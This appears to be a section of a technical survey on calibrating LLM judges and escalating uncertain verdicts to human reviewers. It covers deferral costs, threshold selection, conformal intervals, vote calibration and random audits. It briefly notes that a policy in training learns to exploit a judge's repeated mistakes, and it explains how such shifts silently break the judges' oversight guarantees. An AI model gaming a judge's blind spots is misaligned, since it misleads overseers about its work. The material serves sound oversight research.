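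The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the cost of their mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a review costs $2 + 0.05 × $20 = $3, and the threshold falls to 85%. The same paper points out that errors of unequal cost need different thresholds. If releasing a dangerous answer costs $200 and blocking a safe one costs $5, the system should accept a "safe" verdict only at 99% confidence or higher, but a "dangerous" verdict at 60% or higher.

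*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of a review as the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. But each review also delays the cases behind it, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) sets a threshold that depends on the current backlog.

In training, the harm from an error is harder to estimate. One wrong reward among thousands does little harm, but the policy learns to exploit a mistake that the judge keeps repeating. Overseers therefore gain much more from reviewing a case that resembles many others than from reviewing an unusual one.

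### Choosing the threshold from human labels

A developer can set a confidence threshold by testing it on labelled examples instead of relying on the judge's stated probabilities. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this with a few hundred human-labelled comparisons. The developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The software starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the verdicts that meet the threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It keeps the lowest threshold it reaches before this limit exceeds the 10% disagreement that the target allows.

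The upper limit allows for the chance that the sample has unusually few disagreements. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of 200 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 10%, but the upper limit is about 13%. The threshold passes only if there are 14 or fewer disagreements. If new comparisons come from the same source as the labelled ones, this procedure has at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold that meets the target.

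The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases without a verdict. To simulate different annotators, Jung and colleagues run the judge five times, each with a different set of example preferences in the prompt, and average its probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from the preferences themselves, because examples with random labels still reduced the ECE to 0.113.

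They then arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. If a judge's confidence in a case is below that judge's threshold, the case goes to the next judge. If all three are below their thresholds, the case gets no verdict. The table shows the results over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a target of 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chatbot responses.

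| Method | Summaries: cases judged | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chat: cases judged | Chat: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, every verdict | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence at or above the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold chosen without the upper limit | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold chosen with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

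Taking GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value almost never met the target on chatbot responses. The full method met both targets about as often as promised, but left 44% of the summaries and 37% of the chatbot comparisons for someone else to judge. With five runs per judge, the chat evaluation cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one run per judge, it cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo and still judged 60.9% of cases, almost as many as with five.

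Later work has extended the method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator. In its tests, accepting GPT-4's verdicts at 85% confidence never achieved 85% agreement on two of the four datasets. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidates by making a shortlist that probably contains the response people prefer, then choosing from it or abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) puts uncertain cases through a second mode of evaluation before the judge abstains, which leaves fewer cases without a verdict. It leaves graded and subjective evaluation, where a score distribution would be most useful, to future work.

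### Calling a stronger judge during training

A training run can use a fast reward model for most of the grading and a slower judge when the reward model is uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, compares two responses and measures both how strongly it favours one and how far the pair is from its training data. The system sends only unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, because a close call on a familiar kind of pair may reflect real disagreement, which a stronger judge can't settle.

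| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| 42–44%, chosen at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| 42–44%, the least familiar | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending fewer than half of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved most of the possible improvement. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on unfamiliar pairs, so sending the least familiar 24% took as long as sending 42% at random, but it gave higher accuracy (90.6% compared with 89.1%).

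The effect on a trained policy was less clear. The policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard when the least familiar 18% of pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs were sent, and 28.1% when none were. Differences of one or two points may be noise, because sending 6% of pairs at random gave only 26.5%, and occasional help from a better judge is unlikely to have made the policy worse. The main comparison is with random selection, so it doesn't show whether escalating unfamiliar pairs works better than simply escalating close calls.

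Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding the labels to the reward model's training data. This suits a training run, which can't wait hours for each grade.

### Intervals that contain the human score

A reviewer may prefer a range of plausible scores to a single confidence figure. Conformal prediction can turn any judge's score into an interval that contains the human score with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine versions. The basic procedure has four steps:

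1. Have the judge score a set of responses that people have already rated, say 99 of them.
2. For each response, calculate the gap between the judge's score and the human rating.
3. Sort the gaps and take the 90th smallest.
4. Add this gap to each new score and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

If the 90th smallest gap is 1.2 points, a new score of 3.5 gets an interval from 2.3 to 4.7. The guarantee holds because, if the new response comes from the same source as the other 99, its gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, however inaccurate the judge is.

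This procedure gives every response an interval of the same width, so the intervals don't help a reviewer decide which responses to check. Better versions use the judge's token probabilities to predict where its errors will be large. The table shows results for one of the best, R2CCP, with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge. People rated the responses from 1 to 5, so an interval can be at most 4 points wide.

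| What people rated | Intervals containing the human score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 91.6% | 0.68 |
| Summaries: fluency | 91.8% | 0.89 |
| Summaries: relevance | 93.0% | 1.99 |
| Summaries: coherence | 93.2% | 2.30 |
| Reasoning: school mathematics | 86.9% | 1.82 |
| Reasoning: reading comprehension | 90.6% | 2.91 |

The consistency intervals are narrow enough to be useful, but an interval almost 3 points wide rules out very little. Coverage was less reliable for the reasoning tasks, which had only about 200 rated examples each. Judges of images and text can do even worse. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), the best method achieved 90.0% coverage with an average width of 3.05 on the same scale, and some others gave every response an interval from 1 to 5, which is useless because it covers the whole scale.

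Sheng and colleagues also propose the interval's midpoint as a better score. For GPT-4o mini's fluency grades, using the midpoint instead of the expected score reduced the squared error from 3.41 to 0.44. The rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.32 to 0.33, so the change corrected the level of the scores but hardly affected their order.

### Why training breaks the guarantee

Like Pan and colleagues' intervals, these lose their coverage guarantee once training changes the policy's answers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the judge gives a 5 to answers with a hidden error that deserve a 1. These answers make up 2% of the policy's output when the developer sets the intervals and 20% after training. An interval from 3.8 to 5 excludes the right score for all of them. If the intervals still contain the right score for 90% of the other answers, total coverage falls to 0.8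 × 90% = 72%. The intervals are no wider than before, so the reviewer can't tell from their width that coverage has fallen.

Much milder changes can lower coverage. When Sheng and colleagues set the intervals on summaries of news articles and used them for summaries of dialogue, or the reverse, coverage fell below 90% in most cases. Coverage can also be much lower for some items than the average. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a study of groups of AI models that discuss a question, coverage was 76% overall but as low as 47% for low-confidence items.

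Jung and colleagues' threshold also worked in a test on responses from models absent from the labelled data, which is encouraging, but nobody had trained those models to score well with these judges.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes correcting the intervals by giving more weight to labelled examples whose prompts resemble the new one. This worked on multiple-choice questions from different subjects. In reinforcement learning, however, the answers often change while the prompts stay the same, so comparing prompts would not detect the shift. It is safer to have people periodically rate a fresh sample of the policy's answers and then recalculate the intervals. At about 100 ratings each time, most projects can afford this, though the intervals may be out of date again by the next check.

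### Divided readers or an ignorant judge?

An interval also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. Response B from the opening section, with half its probability on 1 and half on 5, gets an interval from 1 to 5, and so does a response with a fifth of its probability on each score. The two cases may need different treatment, but Sheng and colleagues merge separate ranges into one, arguing that a report of "1 or 5" would confuse doctors and patients.

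Two peaks in the score distribution may mean that readers have different values, as with the poem discussed earlier. In that case, more reviews will only add votes to each side, and if the system records the first reviewer's score of 5 as the truth, the review has made the grade worse. A flat distribution may mean that the judge has no basis for scoring the response, and a person who knows the subject might be able to score it in minutes.

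An overseer can't tell which explanation is right from the shape alone. The score distribution for the physics solution in the opening section also had two peaks, but an answer key would settle its grade. Readers' opinions can also be spread evenly across the scale.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges are less confident where people disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of a set of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the human majority where the judges gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% where the judges abstained. But 81.5% is still a clear majority, so people could probably have settled many of the comparisons on which the judges abstained.

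The findings in earlier sections don't show that judges can separate the two causes. The spread of GPT-4o's scores only weakly tracked human disagreement, PURM's uncertainty rose for both causes, and Li and colleagues trained their judges on simulated raters. Xu and colleagues' reward model outputs two numbers, and it was less accurate on unfamiliar pairs, as intended, but they didn't check whether its close calls were the pairs people disagree on. None of these experiments tests whether two peaks in a judge's distribution correspond to two groups of readers.

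A developer can find out why a judge is uncertain by sending a sample of uncertain cases to three reviewers who work independently. If the reviewers usually agree, the judge's uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge, and more review will help. If opinion is evenly split between two answers, all three reviewers will agree only a quarter of the time.

### Using the full pattern of votes

When a judge has graded the same pair of responses several times, the votes themselves can show which cases are close. A majority vote treats a 5–4 result in the same way as 9–0. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues correct this in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their judge can vote for response A, for response B or for a tie. The method first measures the margin:

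margin = ½ ln((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

It then assigns probabilities to "A is better", "tie" and "B is better" in the proportions

e^(β × margin) : e^η : e^(−β × margin)

where η depends on the share of votes for a tie. The method fits β and the two numbers that determine η to a small set of human labels, using the ranked probability score. Its verdict is A only if A's probability is above 50%, and likewise for B. Otherwise it declares a tie. This rule minimises the average error when mistaking A for B counts twice as much as mistaking either for a tie.

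With β = 1 and η = 0, nine votes to none gives A a 71% chance of being better, so A wins. Five votes to four gives 36% for A, 33% for a tie and 30% for B, so the verdict is a tie, and a reviewer can see that the three probabilities are close.

The table shows accuracy with 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Most common label | Majority vote | Calibrated votes |
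|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 53.3% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 49.8% | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 49.8% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 41.4% | 53.9% | 60.7% |

Calibration improved every result, but some of the improvement comes from learning how common ties are. On factual accuracy, over half of the pairs were ties, but a majority vote declared a tie only about 6% of the time. The calibrated method corrected this but was only three points better than calling everything a tie. The gains in mathematics and safety are more convincing. On translation, the calibrated judge agreed with the other human raters more often than seven of the eight individual raters did.

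The method needs only about 60 to 80 labelled examples, but they should come from the same kind of task and the same prompt that the judge will be used with. The share of ties among Gemini's votes ranged from 12% to 38% across three wordings of a prompt, and settings fitted to translation seldom worked on the other tasks.

### Misread numbers and confident errors

A good estimate of uncertainty is useful only if it changes what a reviewer does. Sheng and colleagues warn that people may misinterpret their intervals, for example by assuming that the middle is the most likely score. The guarantee behind a 90% interval is an average over many responses, but reviewers can easily mistake it for a 90% chance that the interval is right for the response in front of them. Reviewers may also stop reading the numbers, or agree with any verdict that looks confident. Neither Jung and colleagues nor Sheng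 and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to such figures. If reviewers graded each response before seeing the judge's report, their grades would at least be independent of it.

Confident errors are a more serious problem because escalation never brings them to a reviewer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an inexpensive judge that passes uncertain cases to a stronger one, such as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, where answers are right or wrong, people sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 disputed items and with the inexpensive judge on one. But on prose with no reference answer, every language model tested as a judge was near chance and still confident, so an escalation rule would accept many of those verdicts. Probes might help, since Radharapu and colleagues found that probes marked fewer verdicts as confident but that those verdicts were more accurate.

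Escalating to another AI judge also helps little if both judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares cheap, specialised judges with language models and finds that the two tend to be wrong on the same cases.

Overseers should therefore also check a random sample of the verdicts that the system accepted. In the first example, the overconfident judge stated 95% for verdicts that were right 75% of the time. A reviewer who checked 50 of those verdicts would find about 12 errors, rather than the two or three expected from a calibrated judge. At $2 per review, the check costs $100 and reveals a problem that was adding $1,200 in costs. Rare errors are harder to find this way. If 2% of accepted answers contain a hidden flaw, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.
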